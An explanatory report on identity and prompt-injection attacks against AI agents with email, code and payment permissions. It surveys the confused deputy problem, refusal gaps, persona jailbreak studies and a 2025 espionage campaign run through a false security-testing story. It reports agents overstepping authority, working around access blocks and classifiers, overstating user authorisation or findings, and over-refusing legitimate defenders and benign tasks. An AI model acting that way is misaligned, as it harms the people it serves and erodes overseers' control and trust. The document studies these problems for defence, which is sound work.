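# Persona and identity manipulation of AI agents that hold real permissions

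## What is an identity attack on an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts over several steps by calling tools, such as an email account, a command line or a payment service. An identity attack is an attempt to misdirect an agent by deceiving it about who it is, who is asking, or whose words it is reading. Because the agent already has access to these tools, the attacker does not have to steal a password or break into the payment service, and only needs the agent to mistake the attacker's wishes for its owner's.

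The problem is older than language models. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a transfer request from a manager is routine, while the same request from a stranger could be a disaster. Anyone who handles money therefore has to consider who sent a request as well as its content. A human clerk can recognise a voice or ask in person. An agent mostly has to work out where each part of its input came from using the text itself and some labels attached by software.

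### The agent loop

For example, a medium-sized firm might have an AI office assistant that the head of accounts set up and controls. The assistant reads the invoices that suppliers send to a shared mailbox, emails colleagues when something needs explaining, and pays the suppliers from the firm's account.

The language model inside this assistant only takes in text and generates more text. Ordinary software around it does everything else. Suppose the head of accounts asks the assistant to settle the week's invoices. The software gives the model an input containing the standing instructions, a list of the available tools with a note on how to call each, and the new request. The model generates a call to the tool that opens the mailbox. The software executes that call and appends the text of the invoices to the input as another message. It then runs the model again on the longer input, and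 the model generates a call to the payment tool with an amount and an account number. The software makes the payment and appends the receipt, and the cycle repeats until the model generates a marker that ends its turn.

OpenAI (2025) describes this loop in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI also warns that some tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are difficult or impossible to reverse.

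A permission is an action that the surrounding software will carry out when the agent asks for it. The invoice assistant has permission to read the mailbox, email colleagues and pay suppliers. Because the software acts on what the model generates, anyone who can steer the model's next message can spend the firm's money using these permissions. Outsiders can steer it through a supplier's invoice, which ends up in the same input as the request from the head of accounts. The model generates its next tool call from all of that input.

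### Principals and roles

A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions the agent should follow. An agent usually has more than one. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a news summary of the spec's latest revision, reports that under the spec OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. For the invoice assistant, the developer might be a software company that sells such assistants, and the main user is the head of accounts.

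The head of accounts is also the assistant's owner, the person who controls its deployment. Everyone else who can send it messages is a non-owner, including colleagues, suppliers, and any stranger who finds the mailbox's address. A non-owner can still be a principal for some purposes. For example, the head of accounts may want the assistant to tell a colleague whether a bill has gone out, but not to pay a bill because that colleague said so.

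The agent's main clue to all this is the role, a label that marks where a piece of text in the model's input came from. OpenAI's format has five roles: system (messages from OpenAI), developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool (whatever a program returned). Ye and colleagues use no separate developer label, so their "system" label also covers an application's standing instructions. In both schemes, the role also indicates how much authority the text has. Ye and colleagues write that the model should treat text with a tool label as information, never as a command.

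The application attaches the label. OpenAI specifies that the model never generates it, and a supplier who types the word "user" into an invoice does not change the invoice's label. This protection is real but narrow, because a role identifies the channel a message came through, not the person who wrote it. OpenAI's user role covers what end users type, but it is also a "catch-all" for any other data that the model is supposed to receive. OpenAI also concedes that, in applications built on its API, the model cannot know whether there is an end user distinct from the developer. Developers can even supply assistant messages that the model never generated.

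A second weakness is that the model receives the labels as part of one continuous stream of text. Ye and colleagues have evidence that models infer the source of a passage more from how it sounds than from the label around it.

### The instruction hierarchy

The instruction hierarchy is the rule by which a model ranks instructions by source. OpenAI calls its own version the chain of command, and the October 2025 text has six levels:

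1. Root: rules in the Spec itself that no message can override.
2. System: OpenAI's rules that a system message can change but developers and users cannot.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever built the application.
4. User: instructions from the end user.
5. Guideline: defaults that give way even to hints from context.
6. No authority: assistant messages, tool messages, and quoted or otherwise untrusted text inside any other message.

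To decide what to do, the model should first gather the candidate instructions, which are the rules of the Spec and the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It should then discard any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, have been replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes. Text at the bottom level is not a candidate unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to it.

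That exception matters a great deal for an assistant that handles invoices. When the head of accounts tells it to pay the week's bills, the instruction authorizes it to act on the amounts and account numbers in those bills, but not on a line in one of them asking for the staff payroll. Both pieces of text arrive with the tool label, so the model has to distinguish them by judging what its principal meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise explains that the chain of command also covers how a model should fill in details that an instruction leaves open, especially when it works as an agent.

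In one example from the October 2025 Spec, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki page that an attacker has altered. The user did delegate authority to the page, but OpenAI wants the assistant to notice that some of the procedures, such as switching off two-factor authentication, are not what an IT department would normally ask for, and to check with the user before changing anything. More generally, when the origin of an instruction is unclear, the model should lean towards asking before it takes a potentially harmful action.

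OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it has reorganised the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The ranking of sources seems unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Some of the surrounding changes do affect agents. Manipulation by third parties is now one of three listed sources of risk. The principle that a model should control the side effects of its actions has dropped from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it.

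The new version also has a section on memory and context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, a preference the model has inferred from context may never outrank an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles the invoice assistant. In it, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed.

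Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a counterpart to OpenAI's document in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have, and Anthropic uses the text in training. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's document works through principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue.

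Both documents state what their makers want the models to do, which can differ from what the models actually do. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and KIberblick points out that the 2026 version still contains that sentence.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Ye and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack in which low-privilege text wrongly gains the authority of a more privileged role. It has two forms, which differ in the channel the attacker uses.

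In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model through the user channel. For instance, a customer might disguise a message to a sales chatbot as instructions from the company that runs it. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent retrieves, such as an email, a web page or a file. The victim is the agent's user, who asked for something harmless and may never see the hidden instructions. Indirect injection is the more obvious worry for the invoice assistant, because its whole job is to read documents from outsiders.

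Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, which means talking a chatbot out of its rules. In many jailbreaks, the user pleads or argues without claiming higher authority. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only if it imitates a more privileged role.

Some attacks are also hard to classify as direct or indirect. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The pasted text ends with a request to search the user's email for private data and forward it to an unknown address. This request is in a user message, but the user probably did not write it and may not have read it. OpenAI wants the assistant to write the summary and then ask whether the user meant to include the email request.

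### Four kinds of identity attack

Identity attacks differ in what the attacker wants the agent to get wrong, which may be who the agent is, who it is talking to, or which channel a piece of text came through. Somebody may also have planted the mistake earlier in the agent's own records.

A false persona is an invented character or job that the attacker gives the agent so that a forbidden action seems to fit it. Personas are common and harmless in themselves. OpenAI's examples include developers who have the model play a maths tutor or sell cars. A persona becomes an attack when somebody uses it to lift a rule, and OpenAI tells its models not to let lower-ranking text do this by confusing them into playing a different character. The attacker can be the agent's legitimate user and need not lie about who they are. For example, somebody convinces the office's invoice assistant that it is a training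 simulator whose payments are only pretend, and it sends real money. OpenAI's rule for a closely related case is that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in what looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. This leaves a gap, because the model still has to know who is entitled to tell it otherwise.

In impersonation, a person or message poses as the owner, a manager or some other authorised party, while the agent's idea of itself stays the same. In the office, a stranger writes to the assistant as the head of accounts, and the assistant pays the account that the stranger names. This is familiar payment fraud, except that it deceives an agent instead of a clerk. The role label doesn't expose the impostor, because a message sent through the user channel is correctly labelled as a user message. A forged bill in the name of a real supplier is also impersonation.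 The supplier is not a principal, but the owner has authorised the assistant to act on the supplier's bills. OpenAI's rule about changed bank details would catch many such forgeries without anyone having to establish who wrote them.

In role spoofing, text from a low-trust source imitates a message from the user or another trusted role. In the office, a passage inside a supplier's invoice looks to the assistant like a new request from the head of accounts, and the assistant carries it out. Role spoofing differs from impersonation, although both may invoke the same person, because it misrepresents the channel the text arrived through. An email that falsely bears the manager's name is still recognizable as an email, and the firm's software can check the sender's address. The role-spoofed passage is written to look as if it came from outside the invoice. The application has already correctly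 labelled it as tool output, so the attack works only if the model misidentifies where the text came from, a failure known as role confusion.

The fourth kind of deception works through persistent state, the files and memories that an agent reloads in later sessions, including any that describe its persona and its owner. An attacker who gets a false entry into them can be gone by the time it takes effect. Suppose the office assistant's notes come to list a stranger as deputy to the head of accounts. A month later, the assistant accepts that stranger's payment orders. The false entry may have got there through any of the other three deceptions. Storing it can also give it more authority. Under OpenAI's ranking, an instruction takes the level of the message that contains it. If the application loads the notes into its standing instructions, a sentence that had no authority when it arrived in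 an invoice gains the developer's authority.

Some prompt injections are not identity attacks because the attacker makes no false claim about identity. For example, an invoice can contain a bare instruction that imitates nobody, and a careless agent may obey it. Ye and colleagues would resist this distinction. On their account, even a bare command on a web page succeeds because it sounds to the model like something a user would write, so the model still mistakes its source. The two views are compatible, since the distinction classifies what the attacker wrote and their account explains what happened inside the model. The attacker's wording still matters when a firm chooses defences. Checking senders can stop an impostor but not a bare instruction in a genuine supplier's invoice. Privilege separation, which keeps the part of the system that reads invoices from making payments itself, limits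 the damage from both.

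## What changes when the target can send email, run code or move money?

When someone tricks a chatbot, the harm usually comes from the answer. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, so the model can decide whether to refuse mostly by reading the request. Lies about identity matter less. A user might claim to be a nurse to get a franker answer about overdoses, but the model can still consider what harm that answer could do if the claim were false.

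Training a model to spot harmful requests doesn't work for the invoice assistant, because a harmful request can have the same wording as a legitimate one. "Pay this supplier today" and "forward me the thread about the disputed bill" are routine when they come from the head of accounts, but when they come from a stranger, the first is theft and the second is a leak.

Harm starts to depend on who makes a request when a system holds authority on behalf of one person and takes requests from others. An agent with a mailbox, a command line and a bank account holds a lot of that kind of authority. But the line between chatbots and agents is blurry. The requester's identity also matters for a customer-service chatbot that can look up account records, although all it does is talk. And some requests to agents are harmful whoever makes them, such as an order for a forged passport.

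### The confused deputy

Security researchers have called this the confused deputy problem since Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The paper tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. Hardy's team had also set up the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language. The statistics file was in the compiler's own directory, so the team gave the compiler permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file named that file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing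 records.

Every component had worked as designed. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence for its directory, with "no way to keep them apart". Its programmers meant it to use the licence for statistics and the user's authority for the user's output, but its requests to open files didn't indicate which authority it was using.

The invoice assistant is in the same position. Its permission to pay comes from the head of accounts, but suppliers, colleagues and strangers also send it requests and suggestions about whom to pay. When the assistant calls the payment tool, the bank receives a valid instruction from an authorised customer, with no field for whose purpose the payment serves. The bank's check passes for the same reason the operating system's did, because the deputy has the permission.

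This can happen without anyone lying. Hardy's user made no false claim about identity, and a colleague could openly ask the assistant for a thread about salaries that she has no right to see. Unlike a compiler, a language model can consider who is asking and refuse. An identity attack exploits this ability by misleading the model about who is asking.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies one thing and carries the permission to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their output file, so they couldn't have it write to the billing file unless they had access to that file themselves. With the invoice assistant, the account number comes from the invoice and the permission to pay comes from the owner, which is the kind of split Hardy blamed. The firm could limit the problem by having the head of accounts approve each supplier's account once and building a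 payment tool that accepts only approved accounts. An invoice could then influence the amount and date of a payment, but it couldn't introduce a new account.

### Email, code and money

The damage a confused deputy can do depends on its permissions. The table compares three common permissions, assuming the firm has added no special safeguards.

| Permission | What one wrong action can reach | Can anyone undo it? | Who notices? | What further access does it open? |
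|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Everything in the mailbox, and anyone with an address | Rarely, once a message has left the firm | The recipient, who may have no reason to complain | Password resets, and the trust people place in the sender's address |
| Code | Whatever the account running the program can reach | Often for files with backups, never for copied secrets | Possibly nobody | Often email and payments too |
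| Money | The balance, or the payment limit if there is one | Sometimes, if the bank acts before the recipient moves the money | The owner when checking the accounts, or an unpaid supplier | Usually little |

Many online services send password-reset links by email, so an agent that forwards the wrong message can hand over accounts that it has no permission to use itself. The original message stays in the mailbox and the owner has little reason to look at it, which is partly why email looks like the mildest of the three permissions. An attacker who has deceived the assistant can also use it to deceive the owner's colleagues, or their agents, because a message from the assistant's real address passes any check on the sender.

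Suppose the head of accounts also lets the assistant run short programs to tidy up spreadsheets. Those programs could also read saved passwords, delete the ledger or rewrite the files that configure the assistant. The sandbox, a restricted environment that cuts a program off from the rest of the machine and the network, determines how much of this is possible. Without one, an assistant that can run code can do almost anything the machine can do.

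Moving money is in some ways the easiest of the three to contain, though most people would worry about it first. The bank can cap the amount of a payment, and each payment leaves a dated record. The main weakness is late detection. If an impostor diverts a payment due at the end of the month, the real supplier may not complain for several weeks, and by then the money has probably gone.

### Do refusals learned in chat carry over to tools?

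Developers train models to refuse openly harmful requests. In 2024, two groups of researchers tested whether models still refuse when they have tools. In the basic tests, the user asked for something harmful without disguising the request.

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, built BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser. Each task had a chat version. For example, the chatbot was asked to write an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number, and the agent was asked to write such an email to a particular person. To avoid real damage, 77 of the tasks ran on imitation websites. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. Refusals weakened least in Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1, whose agents attempted 11% and 10% of the tasks.

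Kumar and colleagues also looked for the cause. Giving the chatbots dummy tools for tasks such as sending email left them about as robust as before. Putting a Wikipedia page of nearly 25,000 tokens (word fragments) before each request made only Google's Gemini 1.5 more compliant. The researchers therefore suspect that safety training had not covered models calling tools while reading long records of web pages and their own past actions, but they leave this for later work to test.

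Some of their logs also show that a written refusal doesn't reliably predict what an agent will do. In one, a model told to register a social media account with fake personal details apologised three times and then started filling in the name. A chatbot's refusal usually ends with the apology, but the software running an agent can keep prompting the model for the next step.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller gap. The researchers wrote 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment. Each task required two to eight tools, which were imitations with no outside effects. On the main test set, GPT-4o refused 48.9% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1%. The researchers also rewrote tasks from eight of the categories as chat questions that needed no tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat questions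 and 50.0% of the matching agent tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%, respectively.

GPT-4o's gap was about 23 percentage points in AgentHarm and 62 in BrowserART. The BrowserART agents worked through real browser software and had far more to read, which fits the hypothesis about training, but the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. AgentHarm's standing instructions to use all the necessary tools and not ask follow-up questions may also have made refusals rarer. When the researchers added an instruction to refuse malicious or illegal requests, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 48.9% to 82.6%.

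Jailbroken agents also performed harmful tasks well. Andriushchenko and colleagues adapted an existing chatbot jailbreak template, which cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate from 85.2% to 16.7%. On the harmful tasks it then carried out instead of refusing, the model scored 81.9%, almost the same as on harmless versions of those tasks.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes two experiments in which models' safeguards worked less well once the models were built into agents. Chiang and colleagues built a web agent that failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which the underlying model refused on its own. Saha and colleagues found that turning a model into a coding agent made jailbreaks 1.6 times as successful on average.

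All these models are now well out of date, and the 2026 results look quite different. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, includes tests of whether models handle cybersecurity requests safely. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.970 out of 1 on chats from real use, and 0.992 and 0.997 in two sets of simulated agent environments. The other five models in the comparison also did better as agents than in chat. These results make it hard to argue that today's models learn to refuse only in conversation, but they don't prove that the old gap has reversed, because OpenAI did not build the tests as matched pairs. OpenAI also runs agent tests that grade the actions a model takes as well as its final reply, and reports that Astra avoids harmful actions better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

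The improvement has not been uniform. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. The model also resisted direct injection better than attacks through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

A perfect score on any of these refusal tests would still leave the invoice assistant exposed. The tests measure whether a model refuses plainly wrong requests, and "pay this supplier today" isn't one. In another, more relevant set of tests in the Astra report, OpenAI had its models work in realistic office software, including email and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. The table shows how often the models took three kinds of unwanted action,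 first without and then with OpenAI's default instructions on when to stop and ask the user.

| Unwanted action | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | GPT-5.6 Sol with instructions | GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

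Without the instructions, both models went wrong most often with money. OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult, so the rates are not estimates of everyday behaviour. The tasks also relied mainly on confusing circumstances, so they test how carefully a model stays within its authority more than whether it would detect an impostor.

### Can ordinary software block the harm instead?

Agents are arguably easier to protect than chatbots. A chatbot's harmful answer can do damage as soon as somebody reads it, but an agent's payment has to go through other software first. That software can enforce a spending limit without processing the conversation, so nobody can flatter or confuse it into making an exception. *Building Browser Agents* (2025), which draws on experience of running a browser agent in production, takes this view and argues that safe agents require better architecture instead of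 better language models.

Andriushchenko and colleagues mention another advantage. Jailbroken models often start to comply and then refuse. A chatbot may already have given away the information by then, whereas an agent may still have most of the task ahead of it. The refusal helps only if it comes before the irreversible step.

The argument works well for actions that the owner would never want, whoever asked. If the invoice assistant has no reason to delete the ledger, the firm can withhold that permission. It works less well when the same action is right for one requester and wrong for another. Hardy considered having the compiler check file names but rejected the idea, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories and the billing file wasn't the only one that needed protection. New restrictions kept breaking legitimate programs, and new exceptions made secure programs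 vulnerable. Eventually, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". A firm that blocks payments to new accounts has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the rule stops impostors but also suppliers who really have changed banks.

Software controls work best for payments, where a cap and a list of approved accounts cover much of the risk. For code, blocking particular commands achieves little because a program can usually get the same result another way, but a sandbox can put whole areas out of reach. Email is the hardest to control, for many of the same reasons that a chatbot's replies are. Software can check the recipient's address, but whether a colleague should see a particular thread depends on what the thread says and why the colleague wants it.

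An agent may also try to get around a block. OpenAI tested how its models respond to barriers such as an "access denied" error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. Still, an agent that mistakes an impostor's order for its owner's could try to get around a block to carry out that order.

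A more flexible option is to have a second model review risky actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI does this for its agents, and found that the reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action.

In offices, what an agent is authorised to do is often unclear because people seldom spell it out. OpenAI tested its always-on agents, called dots, on sequences of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without the user mentioning it. The agents had to work out the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. They committed no severe breaches, but they moderately overstepped their authority in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten.

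## Does a false persona or job make an agent misuse its tools?

The limits of an agent's authority depend on its job, so an attacker can try to change those limits by lying about the job, as happened with the invoice assistant that mistook itself for a training simulator.

An attacker might give the model a false persona that is only a character, such as a rogue who ignores rules. Playing a character doesn't make a forbidden action more acceptable, so the model can refuse by sticking to its rules. A false job is harder to deal with because it is a claim about the world. If the model really were working in a simulator, as the attacker says, making a payment would be harmless. To refuse, the model has to doubt the story, usually with no way to check it.

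### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known case involves a false job. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

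Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators misled it about the purpose. They presented the operation as defensive security testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. They also split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked harmless alone, without giving Claude the wider context.

Anthropic's summary and full report differ on whose job was false. According to the summary, the operators told Claude that it was an employee of a legitimate security firm. According to the full report, they claimed to work for such firms themselves. Strictly speaking, only the first is a false persona, but either story presents Claude's work as part of an authorised test. The operators did not pose as the agent's owner in either version, because they were giving instructions through accounts they controlled. They lied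 about whether the targets had agreed to the work. An instruction hierarchy is little help against that lie, since the instructions really did come from the user.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, mostly to approve the next stage. At peak activity, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. It also overstated its findings and sometimes reported login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

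The campaign ended because of monitoring, not because the model refused. Anthropic writes that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate, and coordinated with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers, the separate models that flag or block suspicious activity, and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

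Several security specialists were unimpressed. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, quoted Jeremy Kirk of the threat-intelligence company Intel 471, who found "none of the traditional components" of a threat-intelligence report in Anthropic's 13-page account and wanted to hear from one of the targets. Such reports normally list technical traces of an attack, which other defenders can look for in their own systems. Without them, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for most of what happened. Jonathan Allon of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, thought the attack was "bog standard". Arash Shaghaghi of the University of New South Wales denied that fully autonomous attacks had arrived, but agreed that AI now greatly speeds up human attackers.

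These objections are mostly about how new and how autonomous the campaign was, but the evidence about the false job is also incomplete. Anthropic calls role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part, yet the report contains no conversations and no count of refusals. Claude might have carried out the same small tasks without any story about a security firm, in which case it took part mainly because the work was split up.

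### Persona prompts and text answers

Controlled tests can separate the effect of a persona from the rest of an attack, but many measure only what a model writes. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for persona descriptions that made chatbots less likely to refuse. With the best ones, GPT-4o's refusal rate on 520 harmful requests from a standard test set fell from 99.2% to 0.8%.

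The share of harmful answers, however, rose only from 3.7% to 4.4%. The model mostly deflected the requests it no longer refused, instead of fulfilling them. On a second set of 1,200 prompts, which were already jailbreak attempts, the share of harmful answers rose from 25.7% to 33.5%.

The personas were more effective when the researchers combined them with other attacks. Adding them to one existing jailbreak raised GPT-4o's share of harmful answers on the first set from 54.6% to 71.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the persona weakens the model's tendency to refuse, making it more vulnerable to the attacker's other techniques. That would fit the espionage campaign, where the operators combined a false job with task splitting, although the study tested neither of those.

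It is hard to say what these results mean for agents. A chatbot that deflects does no harm, but an agent in the same state might either do nothing useful for the attacker or start calling tools. The browser agents that apologised and then carried on with the task are a reason not to assume that such an agent would be harmless.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Persona Non Grata* that even a plain personality description can make a model's answers much less safe. They wrote 25 personality descriptions of about 50 words each, based on Big Five traits such as conscientiousness and agreeableness. They gave each description to the models and tested them on about 380 prompts covering areas such as violence, privacy and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers 3.3% of the time with no persona and 17.3% of the time on average with one. Three other models averaged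 between 25.2% and 31.6% with a persona.

The choice of persona mattered a lot. A persona low in conscientiousness raised Llama's rate to 41.4%, and a psychopathic one raised the rate for Google's Gemma-3-27B to 53.3%. Reasoning before answering helped only partly. Two models that do this still gave unsafe answers 15.2% and 17.9% of the time across the study's two prompting methods.

These increases are much larger than the one Zhang and colleagues found for personas alone. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues chose their personas for suppressing refusals, and a model can refuse less often without becoming more harmful. Li and colleagues also used extreme personalities to make any effect easier to see, and they tested only open-weight models.

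Developers can also give a downloadable model a personality through activation steering, which adjusts the numbers inside the model as it runs. In the researchers' tests on Llama, a conscientious and agreeable character was among the safest when described in words, with 3.8% unsafe answers, but steering the model towards the same character raised the rate to 81.8%. An attacker who can only send messages can't steer a model this way, but a developer who does so can't judge the model's safety from how nice the persona sounds.

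Both studies covered only text, and the second used single questions with no follow-up. The second study's personas also gave the model no reason to think a harmful request was legitimate. The studies therefore show that a model's character can affect its safety, but not whether a cover story can deceive it.

### Experiments with tools

In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) tested agents that call tools, but varied what the agents were told about the user rather than about themselves. The study reused 176 AgentHarm tasks in harmful and harmless versions. In one condition, the user gave only the task. In another, the user first mentioned a job as a project coordinator and some ordinary hobbies. In the third, the user added one sentence to this biography disclosing a mental health condition.

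The ordinary biography made most agents slightly less likely to do harm. On a score for how fully an agent completed the harmful tasks, DeepSeek 3.2 fell from 38.9% to 32.1% and Gemini 3 Flash from 51.8% to 46.9%. The mental health disclosure lowered the scores further, to 29.2% and 45.1%. Yildirim describes the disclosure's effects as modest, and not all remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

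Agents also became less willing to do harmless work. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the benign tasks with no biography, 38.1% with the ordinary biography and 46.0% with the health disclosure. So at least part of the apparent safety gain is general caution, and users who reveal something about their health may get worse service.

The biography shows that details with no bearing on a task can change what an agent does with its tools, but it isn't an identity attack, because it claims no authority and gives the agent no excuse for the harmful task. The closest thing to a false persona in the study is a short jailbreak text that includes a description of what sort of assistant the model is. It raised DeepSeek's harm score from 38.9% to 85.3% and GPT-5.2's from 10.1% to 23.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 10.2% to 4.3%, apparently because the text made it more suspicious. With the jailbreak,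 DeepSeek never refused, whichever biography it was given. The text also contained rules about how to reply, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the persona.

None of these experiments compares an agent that has a false job with the same agent without one, which is the comparison needed for the espionage case. The malicious-use tests that developers run before releasing a model don't make this comparison either, but they show how often current coding agents refuse openly malicious work.

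Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards, contains two such tests. In the first, Anthropic gave Claude Code 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 that it should help with, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities, and ran each request ten times. In the second, Anthropic gave the models 112 harmful tasks to do by operating a computer. It ran both tests without the classifiers it adds in its products.

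| Model | Refused malicious coding requests | Helped with acceptable coding requests | Refused malicious computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious coding requests and the most malicious computer tasks, so a good score with one set of tools is weak evidence of a good score with another. The averages also don't show whether an attacker would gain by retrying a refused request. Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse about one malicious coding run in ten. Retrying would help if those failures were spread across all the requests, but not if they came from a few requests that always get through.

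In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious Claude Code requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more requests it should have accepted.

The finding most relevant to a false job is in another part of the Mythos 5.1 report. In an automated audit, Anthropic found that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The company's monitoring of internal use also caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. In some of these, the model itself overstated what the user had authorised in order to finish its task, though nobody had lied to it.

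### Real testers make the same claim

Responding to the espionage campaign by training models to refuse anyone who claims to be a security tester would also block real testers, who make the same claim and need help with the same tasks.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse to help cybersecurity defenders. They used 2,390 prompts from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every prompt was legitimate. The three models in the study, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the prompts. Refusals were most common for some of the most urgent work, such as making a system harder to attack, where the rate was 43.8%.

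The models more often refused students who said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or the student's defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the others. Students may have explained themselves more when asking for something sensitive, so the researchers removed the explanations and kept the tasks the same. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which suggests that the explanations themselves made the models more likely to refuse. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, because attackers often make them.

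This seems to contradict the espionage case, in which a story about security testing apparently persuaded Claude. The models, tasks and settings were all different, and the competition prompts were single text questions with no tools. But both outcomes can follow from the same problem: anyone can make the claim. If attackers and honest testers make it equally often, it doesn't change the odds that a user is honest. A model will therefore help some spies if it believes the claim, and turn away some students if it treats the claim as a warning sign. Judging the wording better can't help much, because a competent impostor will copy it.

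Campbell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for defensive agents, though they did not test this. A person can rephrase a question after a refusal, but an agent responding to a break-in may fail at the task. Its standing instructions also probably include the same statement of authorisation that made the chat models more likely to refuse.

Refusing everyone does more harm as models get better at security work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the model refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. Meanwhile, organisations with special access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software, found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to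 more security teams* (2026). An attacker could have exploited any that were serious enough.

### Checking customers outside the conversation

Developers mainly respond by checking who a customer is before the conversation starts, instead of leaving that judgment to the model. They relax the safeguards only for customers who pass.

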